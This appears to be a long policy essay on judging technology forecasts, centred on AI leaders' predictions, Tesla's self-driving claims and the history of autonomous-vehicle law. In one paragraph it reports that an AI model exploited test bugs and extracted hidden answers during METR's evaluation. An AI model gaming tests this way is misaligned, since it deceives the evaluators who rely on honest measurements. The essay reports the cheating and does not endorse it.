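The rule fits the forecasts from early 2025 fairly well. Amodei's claim about code came true for some Anthropic teams at a multiple of 1.2 and for the whole company at 1.8 or more. Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human has already reached 1.5 and may well pass 3. But five of the ten settled predictions came true at a multiple below 1, earlier than the rule predicts. Waiting longer than the speaker suggested would have been a mistake for OpenAI's prediction about discoveries or Amodei's warning about biological weapons.

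The rule also gives very wide ranges over longer periods. Applied to Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI, it gives a range from mid-2027 to early 2032. Todd fitted the rule to short forecasts after seeing how they turned out, and there is no evidence yet that longer forecasts run late in the same proportion.

A more serious weakness of his comparison is that leaders and outsiders were mostly answering different questions. LEAP's questions were about benchmark scores and revenue, both of which grew extremely fast. The leaders' best-known claims were about AI doing jobs or outperforming people altogether, where change was slower. A superforecaster asked in March 2025 whether AI would write 90% of all code by September would probably have said no, and been right. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. So the choice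 of questions partly explains why the leaders' forecasts were too early and the outsiders' too late.

The verdict also depends on when the predictions were graded. At the end of 2025, jessicata graded predictions about that year, found that most had overestimated AI, and warned that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Todd graded in October 2026, just after the breakthroughs in mathematics. In January 2026, the leaders would have looked much worse and the outsiders much better.

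Such questions will be harder to settle with benchmarks in future. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden answers, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. Whether Schrittwieser's forecast was right already depends on how reliable models are required to be. By February 2026 they could complete eight-hour tasks half the time, but in April they could complete only three-hour tasks 80% of the time.

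Some forecasters outside the companies also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group that included the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% in July 2026, which is equivalent to a wait multiple of about 1.3. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

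These forecasters weren't selling an AI system, which suggests that commercial interest isn't the only reason for early dates. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, offered another reason in Fortune (2025): people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies building on them. In that case, AI companies' leaders may sincerely believe their forecasts and still be a poor sample of expert opinion.

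## Judging a forecast by its speaker, audience and legal risk

Many developers have too few forecasts with known outcomes for their track record to mean much. A company may also give its investors dates that are too early and its regulator dates that are too late. When the record doesn't help, a regulator can consider the circumstances of a forecast by asking who gains if people believe it, who the audience is, what consequences the speaker would face for a false statement, and whether the speaker has money at stake.

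### Who gains if people believe the date

An early date helps a company raise capital. Ten days after Musk's robotaxi forecast in April 2019, Tesla announced a sale of shares and convertible bonds that raised more than $2 billion. An early date can also attract engineers, who would rather join a project that is close to succeeding, and customers, who may pay for a feature before it exists. In May 2021 Tesla was selling "Full Self-Driving" on its website for $10,000, according to Fortune (2021), while telling buyers there that the features did not make the car autonomous.

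A company may also want to hurry a government into policies it favours. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and asked for tighter chip export controls and a rapid expansion of the power supply for AI. Both are easier to justify if the technology is close. But Anthropic also asked the government to get better at testing AI models for security risks, which is harder to explain as self-interest.

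Forecasting a late date for a capability can keep a product out of a regulated category or postpone an expensive duty. It can also reduce a company's legal risk, because an executive who says a danger is a year away creates evidence that the company knew about it.

American carmakers had strong reasons to give late dates for cleaner cars in 1970, when Congress was considering a bill requiring a 90% cut in new cars' emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year. Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice-president of Ford, warned that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles". Congress passed it anyway, as part of that year's Clean Air Act amendments, but allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant a one-year delay if the technology wasn't ready. The companies' main option was the catalytic converter, which turns pollutants in the exhaust into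 less harmful gases. As the deadline approached, Ernest Starkman, a vice-president of General Motors, said that having to put converters on all its 1975 cars could conceivably stop the company's entire production.

The EPA refused the delay in 1972, the companies sued, and a federal appeals court ordered the agency to reconsider. In April 1973 the EPA granted the extra year and set weaker interim limits. The national hydrocarbon limit became 1.5 grams per mile instead of 0.41. Production did not stop, and most new American cars had converters in the 1975 model year, including nearly all of those made by General Motors.

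The companies were clearly wrong about converters, but it is harder to say whether they were wrong about the original limits. Further delays pushed the full hydrocarbon limit back to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. Honda had already met the 1975 limits in government tests with an engine that needed no converter, although in a small car. Perhaps the other companies really couldn't have met the limits in 1975, or perhaps they tried less hard once they had more time. If a regulator believes a forecast of delay and relaxes the deadline, companies can slow their work and so make the forecast come true.

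California had a clearer test in 1964. The carmakers told the state that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. State law would make controls compulsory once California had approved two devices, whoever made them. In June the state approved four from independent suppliers, and by August the carmakers had decided that they could equip their 1966 models. The suppliers had as much to gain from an early date as the carmakers had from a late one, but the state could test the suppliers' working devices.

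Regulators, like the companies they regulate, can wrongly predict what a rule will cost. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 rules. The predicted total was too high for 14 and too low for three. Most of these predictions were the regulators' own, so the study doesn't measure how much companies exaggerate, though agencies often get their cost data from industry.

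For rules made by the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency, estimates of unit cost, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were too high about as often as they were too low. Total costs were lower than forecast partly because the rules achieved less than expected, since some firms didn't comply and agencies had misjudged the starting conditions. Forecasters did consistently overestimate unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, and unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason. A company that says it can't meet a standard by a certain date may be basing that forecast on how fast it would move without a requirement.

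### Whether the speaker believes it

A developer with a motive to mislead may still believe its own forecasts. Many probably do, since the industry tends to attract optimists, who may then spend years among colleagues who agree with them. Observers can't know for certain what an executive believes, but some evidence could help them distinguish sincere optimism from deception.

| Evidence | If the speaker believes the date | If the date is a tactic |
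|---|---|---|
| Statements to different audiences | Roughly the same date for everyone | Earlier for investors, later for regulators |
| Internal plans and emails | Budgets and staffing depend on the date | Staff privately plan for another date |
| Changes to the date | They follow engineering results | They follow fundraising or pending legislation |
| Personal finances | The speaker keeps or buys shares | The speaker sells while the promise holds up the price |

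None of this is conclusive. An executive might sell shares to pay a tax bill, and a company that believes its forecast date might still make a cautious internal plan in case the date is wrong. Internal documents are the most informative, but outsiders rarely see them unless a court or a public-records law forces their release.

Even a sincere forecast can reflect the speaker's interests. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), George Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the same file from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sought $100,000. They assigned each student to one side and offered a bonus for correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. Students on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $14,500 higher than those on the other side. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, the gap shrank by more than half when students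 learned which side they were on only after reading the file.

So a regulator may need to adjust a developer's forecast date whether or not the developer is honest. Honesty matters more when choosing a remedy. The threat of a fine might stop an executive from announcing a date they know is false, but it would do little to correct one who, every year for ten years, has sincerely expected success the next year.

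### What Tesla told California and what it told everyone else

When Tesla classed its test version of Full Self-Driving as Level 2 in late 2020, it avoided the need for a permit and the public scrutiny that comes with one. Permit holders in California must report how often a human takes over from the system, and the DMV publishes the figures. Electrek reported that Tesla told the state it was testing its autonomous system on private roads in California, and on public and private roads in states without the same disclosure rules.

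PlainSite later published Tesla's correspondence with the DMV and the department's own notes. These documents and Musk's public statements are an unusually full record of what one company told different audiences within a few months.

| Date | Audience | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | DMV | The city-driving feature will still be Level 2 after its full release |
| January 2021 | Investors | Musk is "highly confident" that the car will drive itself more reliably than a human this year |
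| 9 March 2021 | DMV | Tesla is at Level 2 and can't say whether it will reach Level 5 by the end of the year |
| 13 March 2021 | Musk's Twitter followers | About 2,000 owners now have the test version, with no accidents so far |
| May 2021 | Customers | Full Self-Driving costs $10,000 and requires "active driver supervision" |

In a letter quoted by Muscle Cars and Trucks, Tesla's lawyers wrote that the city-driving feature "continues to firmly root" the car in Level 2. The March entry comes from the memo in which a DMV official recorded that Musk's claim did not match "engineering reality". The same memo, as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Confesses to California DMV Self-Driving Tech is Overhyped* (2021), includes Tesla's explanation that "Elon is extrapolating on the rates of improvement".

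That explanation makes it more plausible that Musk believed what he said. Someone who has watched a system improve quickly may well expect it to keep improving at that rate, because the rarest problems don't show up until later. But the memo also shows that Tesla's own staff would not vouch for the result. Tesla told the DMV that it couldn't say whether 2021 was realistic, six weeks after Musk told investors he was highly confident about that year.

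The DMV got the more accurate forecast, since Full Self-Driving still needed supervision at the end of 2021 and for years afterwards. It had asked the person who ran the software, and both sides could use the SAE levels to be precise. But Tesla also had an interest in what it told the DMV, because it benefited from the Level 2 classification and could keep that classification more easily by describing its plans one feature at a time. Axios concluded that Tesla had one message for customers and investors and another for legal authorities.

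The DMV responded to the difference. On 21 April 2021 Miguel Acosta, the head of its autonomous vehicles branch, wrote to Tesla, cautioning it about how it communicated, according to International Business Times. By May the department was reviewing whether Tesla had broken DMV advertising rules.

### How much a biased expert can communicate

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what a listener can learn from an expert who wants something slightly different. In their model, the expert knows a fact and sends a message about it, and the listener then chooses an action. The expert faces no direct penalty for any message, and the listener can't check it. Both know how much their interests differ.

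Suppose a new technology will arrive within the next ten years, with every date equally likely, and only the developer knows when. The regulator wants to be ready on exactly that date. The developer wants the regulator to be ready a year later, which would give the developer a year without rules. If the ten years are put on a scale from 0 to 1, the developer's bias is 0.1.

The regulator can't believe a precise date here. If it took dates at face value, a developer whose product was four years away would say five. If it expected this and subtracted a year, the developer would say six. No fixed correction works, because the developer can allow for it.

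A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only "soon", meaning within three years, or "later", meaning after that. The regulator then prepares for the middle of the range it is given, which is one and a half years away for "soon" and six and a half for "later".

- If the technology is two years away, the developer wants the regulator to prepare for year three. "Soon" misses that by a year and a half and "later" by three and a half, so the developer truthfully says "soon".
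- If it is four years away, the developer wants year five. "Later" is now closer, so the developer truthfully says "later".
- If it is exactly three years away, the developer wants year four. Both messages miss by two and a half years, so the developer doesn't mind which to send.

Three years, or 0.3 on the scale, is the only dividing line at which the developer has no reason to lie on either side. The number of different messages that the regulator can believe is the largest whole number N for which:

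**2 × N × (N − 1) × bias < 1**

With a bias of 0.1, two messages give 0.4, which is allowed, and three give 1.2, which isn't. For three messages to work, the bias would have to be under about ten months. At two and a half years or more, the developer can't say anything that the regulator should believe. (It is also always possible for the regulator to ignore everything and the developer to talk nonsense, since neither would gain by being the first to change.)

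Even two crude messages still help the regulator. Without any advice, the regulator would prepare for year five and typically be wrong by about 2.9 years (root-mean-square error). With the two messages, the typical error falls to about 1.8 years. But if this developer announces "March 2030" instead of "later", the regulator learns nothing more from the specific date.

The message that goes against the developer's interest is also the more precise one. "Soon" narrows the date to a three-year range, while "later" leaves a seven-year range. If a developer instead wants the regulator to expect the technology a year too early, the dividing line moves to seven years and "more than seven years away" becomes the more precise message. So a regulator has more reason to give weight to a forecast when a company that profits from excitement says something will take a long time, or when a company that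 dislikes regulation says a danger is close.

Unlike the regulator in the model, real regulators usually deal with the same company again, so a developer that expects to need their trust later may be honest now to keep it. But reputation isn't always an effective check. Investors kept listening to Musk after many missed dates, and Sobel showed in a later paper that a dishonest adviser may tell the truth for a while in order to be believed when more is at stake.

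Regulators can also check some claims. A company can show how often its car needs help today and how quickly that number is falling, even though nobody can verify a 2030 arrival date in 2026. If companies can withhold this evidence but can't fake it, a regulator can reasonably suspect that a company withholding its figures has bad ones, which gives companies with good figures a reason to publish.

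Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a claim made publicly to two audiences is sometimes more believable than one made privately, because a lie that would help with one audience would hurt with the other. If Tesla had been required to give the DMV and its investors the same date at the same time, an early date might have brought questions about permits and a late one might have hurt the share price.

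The model is too pessimistic in these respects but too optimistic in assuming that the developer knows the answer. A developer may be mistaken as well as biased, in which case removing the bias would still leave the regulator with a poor forecast. The assumption that false messages carry no penalty also needs checking against the law.

### What a false statement costs

American securities law strongly protects companies whose forecasts turn out wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. An investor who sues over one will usually lose if the company identified it as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without those warnings, the investor has to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

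Congress sensibly protected projections because companies would stop publishing them if every miss could lead to a lawsuit, and investors would then know less. But an executive who sincerely believes in an unrealistic date therefore takes very little legal risk by announcing it. The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still bring its own case.

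Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín applied these rules in *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, a proposed class action by Tesla shareholders over what the company and Musk had said about driver assistance between February 2019 and February 2023. She dismissed it on 30 September 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024), she found that most of the statements were covered by the safe harbour, too general to sue over, or not false when Tesla made them. People often remember the case for the second of these grounds, "puffery", the legal term for boasts too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Jalopnik's *Even Elon Musk’s Lawyers Don’t Think Autonomous Teslas Are Coming Soon* emphasised that Musk's own side had argued this.

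The shareholders also failed to show that Musk knew more than he admitted. They pointed out that he sold about $39.4 billion of Tesla shares during the period, but Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the judge said this did not show he was cashing out at other shareholders' expense. She allowed them to amend their complaint. The dismissal therefore did not establish that Musk's forecasts were reasonable. A legislator who relied on his boasts would have taken them more seriously than the law expects an investor to.

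Claims about a product already on sale get less protection. California's DMV brought a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and an administrative law judge held a five-day hearing in 2025. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla argued that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. The judge rejected this argument and placed Tesla's naming in an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The department adopted the decision in December (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

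The penalty was mild. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California, but the DMV first gave the company time to correct its marketing. Tesla had already begun to describe Full Self-Driving as supervised, and it then stopped using the name "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. In February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). By then Tesla had been using one or both names to sell cars for more than 11 years.

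Customer lawsuits may yet cost more. In August 2025 a federal court allowed some California buyers and lessees to sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving marketing. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, notes that the court had dismissed their warranty claims but let their fraud and negligence claims continue. Tesla did not dispute that it had not delivered a car that could drive itself across the country, or that it had not applied to deploy a Level 3 vehicle in California. The ruling did not decide whether Tesla had deceived the buyers and lessees.

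A regulator should therefore give more weight to a company's formal description of what its system does now than to a date its chief executive gives investors. It can also increase the legal risk of a false answer by asking for it in writing, in a permit application or under oath. This works best for questions about the present, such as what the company's engineers currently expect and which tests the system still fails, because an honest but mistaken forecast about 2030 would carry no penalty.

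### How Anthropic worded its risks for investors

Anthropic has made forecasts to several audiences, and the legal consequences differ by audience. Its March 2025 blog post was more definite about when powerful AI would arrive than its submission to the White House was. In September 2026, Amodei warned that AI might be only six to 12 months from being able to command a swarm of agents that takes over the whole internet, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

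The next month, Anthropic filed a prospectus with the SEC to sell shares to the public. Ortutay quotes warnings from the prospectus that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes similar warnings. None of the warnings quoted in either report includes a date or a probability, although Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

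Companies have a good legal reason to leave dates out of a prospectus. The statutory safe harbour does not cover statements in connection with an initial public offering, and investors who sue over a material falsehood in the prospectus generally don't have to prove the company knew it was false. A careful lawyer would probably remove "six to 12 months" even if everyone at Anthropic believed it, so the missing dates are poor evidence that the company has privately changed its mind.

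The length of the warnings is not good evidence either. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 pages, compared with 38 in the filing of the rocket and AI company SpaceX. But a company can be sued for leaving out a risk that later hurts investors, and it loses little by listing one that never materialises. Safety also helps Anthropic sell its products, so even an alarming passage may not go against its interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company had instead played down the danger to sound like a normal business, mentioning existential risk only briefly.

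Anthropic's business plan is more revealing. As Mowshowitz reads it, the plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A regulator can infer that the company takes the prospect seriously, but not when it expects to succeed.

### Whether the speaker has money at stake

Anthropic has also committed large sums based on its view of the future. Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could put the company in default on other agreements. Anthropic says it has underestimated its computing needs before, but if it overestimates them this time, it will pay for equipment it can't fully use.

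These contracts are strong evidence that Anthropic expects demand for AI to keep growing. They are much weaker evidence of when it expects powerful AI, because the company could fill its data centres with ordinary coding and office work. Its shareholders, lenders and suppliers would also bear much of any loss. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, about a sixth of what it had committed to spend.

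A regulator can test whether a commitment supports a particular date by asking what the company would lose if the technology came two years late. Tesla's Cybercab does fairly well on this test because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla can't sell it as an ordinary car if the software isn't ready, so every one it builds too early ties up money. Advance sales of Full Self-Driving put the cost of delay on customers instead, since Tesla had their $10,000 whether the software arrived in 2021 or 2026.

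## Tracing the effect of forecasts on self-driving car rules

Between 2011 and 2018, while developers were promising self-driving cars within a few years, legislators in America and Britain began writing laws for them. Some of these laws might have come at the same time even without the promises, because companies were also lobbying, governments wanted the research jobs, and test cars were already on public roads.

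### Three questions about influence

Anyone tracing the effect of a forecast on a rule can ask:

- **Does the law, its preamble or the hearing record mention a predicted date?** A legislator who quotes a date has at least heard it, though politicians also quote forecasts to support what they already wanted to do.
- **Did the rule's deadline follow the forecast?** If companies promise cars for 2021 and a bill requires standards by 2020, the drafters may have worked backwards from the promise. A forecast made after the vote can't have affected it.
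- **Could crashes, lobbying or party control explain the timing as well?** It helps to compare places. Every state legislature could hear the same national forecasts, yet only Nevada, Florida and California had passed self-driving laws by the end of 2012, so something local must have made the difference.

A forecast's influence on a rule is documented if officials gave the forecast date as a reason for acting and the rule's timetable fits that date. It is plausible if the timetable fits and officials probably knew the date, but nothing shows that they relied on it. It is unsupported if there is no sign of the forecast, or if something else explains the timing well enough. A documented influence may still not be the main one.

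| Decision | Predicted date on record | Does the timetable fit? | Other explanations | Influence of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada's law, 2011 | None | Unclear | Google's lobbying | Unsupported |
| California's law, 2012 | Only at the signing | Yes | Google's lobbying, cars already on the road | Plausible |
| US federal guidance, 2016 | The Transportation Secretary named 2021 in an interview | Yes | The administration was about to leave office | Plausible |
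| House vote on the SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | Several carmakers had announced 2021 | Yes | Industry wanted one national rule | Plausible |
| The Senate's failure to vote, 2018 | None | No | Disputes over state powers and lawsuits | Unsupported |
| UK review of driving law, 2018 | 2021, in the announcement | Yes | Industrial policy | Documented |
| US crash-reporting order, 2021 | None | No | Crashes, a new administration | Unsupported |
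| California's suspension of Cruise, 2023 | None | No | A crash | Unsupported |

### Nevada and California

Nevada passed the first American law on self-driving cars in June 2011. Google's lobbyist, David Goldwater, told legislators that the technology would be safer than human drivers, save fuel and help the economy, the New York Times reported at the time. None of these arguments depended on when self-driving cars would arrive. Google's cars had already covered more than 140,000 miles, and the company needed clear permission to test them. Nevada's motor vehicle department had its regulations in force by March 2012 and gave Google the first test licence that May.

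California followed in September 2012. The best-known prediction linked to the law is Sergey Brin's forecast that self-driving cars would be ready within five years, but he made it at the signing ceremony, after the legislature had voted. Legislators may have heard similar forecasts earlier. The law's opening findings mention companies already testing on the state's roads and give no date for when the cars would be ready.

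The law gave the DMV until 1 January 2015 to adopt rules for both testing and public use. That would have put the rules in place more than two years before Brin's deadline, which is consistent with legislators believing the cars were close. But they may just as well have chosen two years because regulations often take about that long.

The DMV's rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, but the DMV missed the deadline for the rest. In December 2015 it published a draft that would have required a licensed driver in every car, and Google said it was "gravely disappointed". The rules for cars with no driver took effect in April 2018. The DMV took 66 months instead of the 27 the legislature had allowed, a wait multiple of 2.4, slightly worse than the estimated median for the carmakers' own predictions.

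The public lost little from the regulator's delay because the companies were late too. No company had a driverless service ready to launch in 2015, and Waymo received the first permit to test without a driver in October 2018, six months after the rules allowed it. Google had more reason to complain than the public, because in October 2015 it had given a blind man, Steve Mahan, a ride through Austin with nobody else in the car. Texas had no self-driving law at the time.

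### The federal guidance and the SELF DRIVE Act

The US Department of Transportation, then run by Anthony Foxx, published its first detailed policy on self-driving cars in September 2016. The policy was voluntary and asked developers to explain how they had dealt with 15 safety topics. *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021), a blog post, repeats a claim that Foxx had predicted "fully autonomous cars everywhere by 2021". He made a milder prediction to The Verge in 2016, saying that autonomous vehicles would be "in operation across the country" by 2021. But he also said that his daughter, who would turn 16 that year, wouldn't have a driving licence because she would be using a service.

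Foxx evidently thought the cars were close, and he had chosen the same year as Ford, BMW and Volvo, so the companies' dates plausibly sped up the guidance. But his department had another reason to hurry, because the Obama administration had only four months left.

Congress had also heard from Missy Cummings, a Duke University roboticist with no product to sell. At a Senate hearing in March 2016, where Google, General Motors and Lyft also testified, she said that self-driving systems were "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment".

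Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in July 2017, and the House passed it without opposition on 6 September. The bill would have stopped states from setting their own standards for the design and performance of self-driving cars. It would also have let each manufacturer sell more cars that didn't meet existing federal standards, such as cars without a steering wheel. The limit for each manufacturer would have risen from 2,500 a year to 25,000 in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third and fourth.

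Those numbers are the best evidence that forecasts influenced the bill. If it had become law at the end of 2017, the limit of 100,000 would have applied from about the start of 2020, when the companies expected to begin production. A limit that high is useful only if somebody might soon want to build that many cars. (Waymo's whole fleet in 2026 was far smaller, and its cars had steering wheels.) But the drafters may have set a high limit because the industry asked for one, without much thought about when companies would need it.

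The Senate's version, the AV START Act, passed its committee unanimously but never came to a vote in the full Senate. Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* gives several reasons. Cities and some senators feared that the bill would override too much state and local law. Trial lawyers objected that customers might have to accept private arbitration instead of suing, and Democrats worried about lorry drivers' jobs. Five senators, led by Dianne Feinstein of California, explained their opposition in a public letter in March 2018.

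That same month, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Her death probably didn't help the bill, but opposition had been building since the previous autumn. The senators also complained that the bill set no timetable for new safety standards. Its sponsors added one in December, but Feinstein and two of her allies still refused to support the bill. The argument was mainly about who would make the rules and who could sue, so a better forecast of when the cars would arrive probably wouldn't have settled it.

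Missed forecasts may have mattered more later. Latta tried again in 2021, the year by which many companies had promised self-driving cars, but his bill didn't get out of committee. The Eno Center for Transportation notes that it had less energy behind it than his first attempt, which came at the height of the hype.

### Federal legislation in December 2026

More than nine years after the House vote, the United States still has no law setting a national framework for self-driving cars. Latta introduced a third SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. It would create federal safety standards by September 2027 and override state restrictions, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her name and voted against it. The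 bill had gone no further by late November. FutureSearch's *Federal AV legislation signed by January 2027* gave a 1% chance that such a law would be signed by 3 January, when the new Congress takes over.

Driverless lorries have come closer to a federal law. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a section on them in a $580 billion highway bill. The section would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard and require manufacturers to show that a driverless lorry is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Despite the article's title, only a House committee has passed the bill, by 62 to 2 in May.

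Congress has extended the existing transport law until 11 December 2026 (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026). Democrats won control of the House in November. Safety campaigners want Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee next year, to drop the bill, but he has said that he would not be "starting from scratch" (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026).

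The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, can act without a new law, but lawmakers from both parties have called it too slow (Yurk, 2025, *Lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill*). In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement that driverless cars have a brake pedal, which would help Tesla's Cybercab. It also plans to set tests for how self-driving cars behave and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) connects these tests with recent incidents in which Waymo's cars drove through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to stop for school buses.

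Predicted dates probably matter less in this round than they did in 2017, because both sides can now argue from what the cars have done. Lobbying remains a strong alternative explanation for the timing. Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) reported in February that manufacturers were lobbying more as Congress prepared the bill.

### Britain's target of 2021

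In November 2017 the British government announced that it wanted fully self-driving cars, with no human operator, on the roads by 2021. This was a target, but ministers soon used the same date as a forecast. In March 2018 they asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that recommend legal reforms, to spend three years reviewing driving law. In announcing the review, they cited an estimate that self-driving cars would be on British roads by 2021, the year the review was due to end.

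The date's influence on the review is documented, but it is less clear where ministers got the date. Several carmakers had already chosen 2021, but an ambitious year also suited the government's aim for Britain to lead the industry.

Parliament passed its first law without waiting for the review. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 made insurers compensate people hurt by a car that was driving itself, and let the insurers recover the money from whoever was at fault. It applied only to cars the government had listed as able to drive themselves, and the government had listed none by the time Parliament passed a fuller law six years later.

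The Commissions reported in January 2022, and the Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. At the time, ministers hoped for cars without safety drivers as soon as 2026. In 2025 a new government moved implementation to the second half of 2027, according to Auto Express' *Driverless cars won’t get UK green light until 2027*. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* still gave that date in 2026.

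The government brought forward the part of the Act that covers taxis and buses. Operators have been able to apply for permits for automated passenger services since 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). By early September, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September, but under an ordinary private-hire licence, which requires a licensed driver behind the wheel.

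Operators in London also need consent from Transport for London, the city's transport authority, which hadn't published its criteria by October, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee noted that driverless passenger services had not yet launched in Europe, and it was not convinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's streets.

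On the government's present schedule, Britain will have taken more than nine years from the start of its review to bring the full law into force. If the cars had arrived in 2021, they would have been about six years ahead of the law. The 2021 forecast was badly wrong about the technology, but it got a slow process started. With a more accurate forecast, ministers might have begun later, and Britain could now be further from having a law just as companies are ready to use one.

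### Rules that followed crashes

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. It had been investigating crashes in Teslas that were using Autopilot, and President Biden had taken office five months earlier. Those two facts explain the timing of the order without reference to any forecast. The order relied on an existing power to demand information from manufacturers, so it took effect within weeks.

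Before then, the agency had learned of many such crashes from news reports and complaints. By mid-May 2022, companies had reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, 273 of them in Teslas. These figures don't show which system was safest, because companies did not have to report how many miles their customers had driven with each one. Peters and colleagues note that the highway bill now before Congress would direct the Department of Transportation to formalize this kind of reporting.

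California acted even faster against Cruise. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after one of its robotaxis dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco. The agency judged that the cars were not safe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

The crash fully explains the date of the suspension, but the DMV could act within weeks because its 2018 regulations, written under the 2012 law, let it suspend a permit immediately. The federal reporting order also let NHTSA penalize Cruise, which agreed in September 2024 to pay $1.5 million because its reports to the agency had left out the dragging. To respond quickly to a crash, a regulator must already have the necessary powers, so it has to obtain them based on some expectation of when they will be needed.

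### What it cost to act on early dates

Some of the early rules were premature. In 2011 Nevada banned texting at the wheel but exempted people whose cars were legally driving themselves. It also created a driving licence endorsement for people who would operate such cars. Legislators had imagined owners sitting in their own cars, but robotaxi passengers don't need a licence. Nevada had to revise its law in 2013, and Britain kept a legal list of self-driving cars that had no cars on it. These mistakes wasted some officials' time but don't seem to have hurt anyone.

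The SELF DRIVE Act could have been a more serious mistake. It would have limited the states' powers immediately, while giving federal officials two years just to require safety reports from manufacturers and longer to write new standards. The House version would have barred states from imposing "unreasonable restrictions" on self-driving cars. Cruise might have argued in 2023 that its suspension was an unreasonable restriction, and a court would have had to decide.

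Other rules took effect years before they proved useful. California's permit system was little used in 2014, but it gave officials data on the test cars and was in place when driverless taxis reached San Francisco. Starting early also gave officials time to discover that their first draft, which required a driver in every car, would have banned the driverless cars they were preparing for.

The most serious harm was probably the neglect of cars already on the road. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, drove into the side of a lorry. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, concluded on 12 September 2017 that Tesla's design had let Brown rely on the system too much and use it on a road it wasn't meant for. The board asked NHTSA to verify that carmakers were limiting Level 2 systems to suitable conditions.

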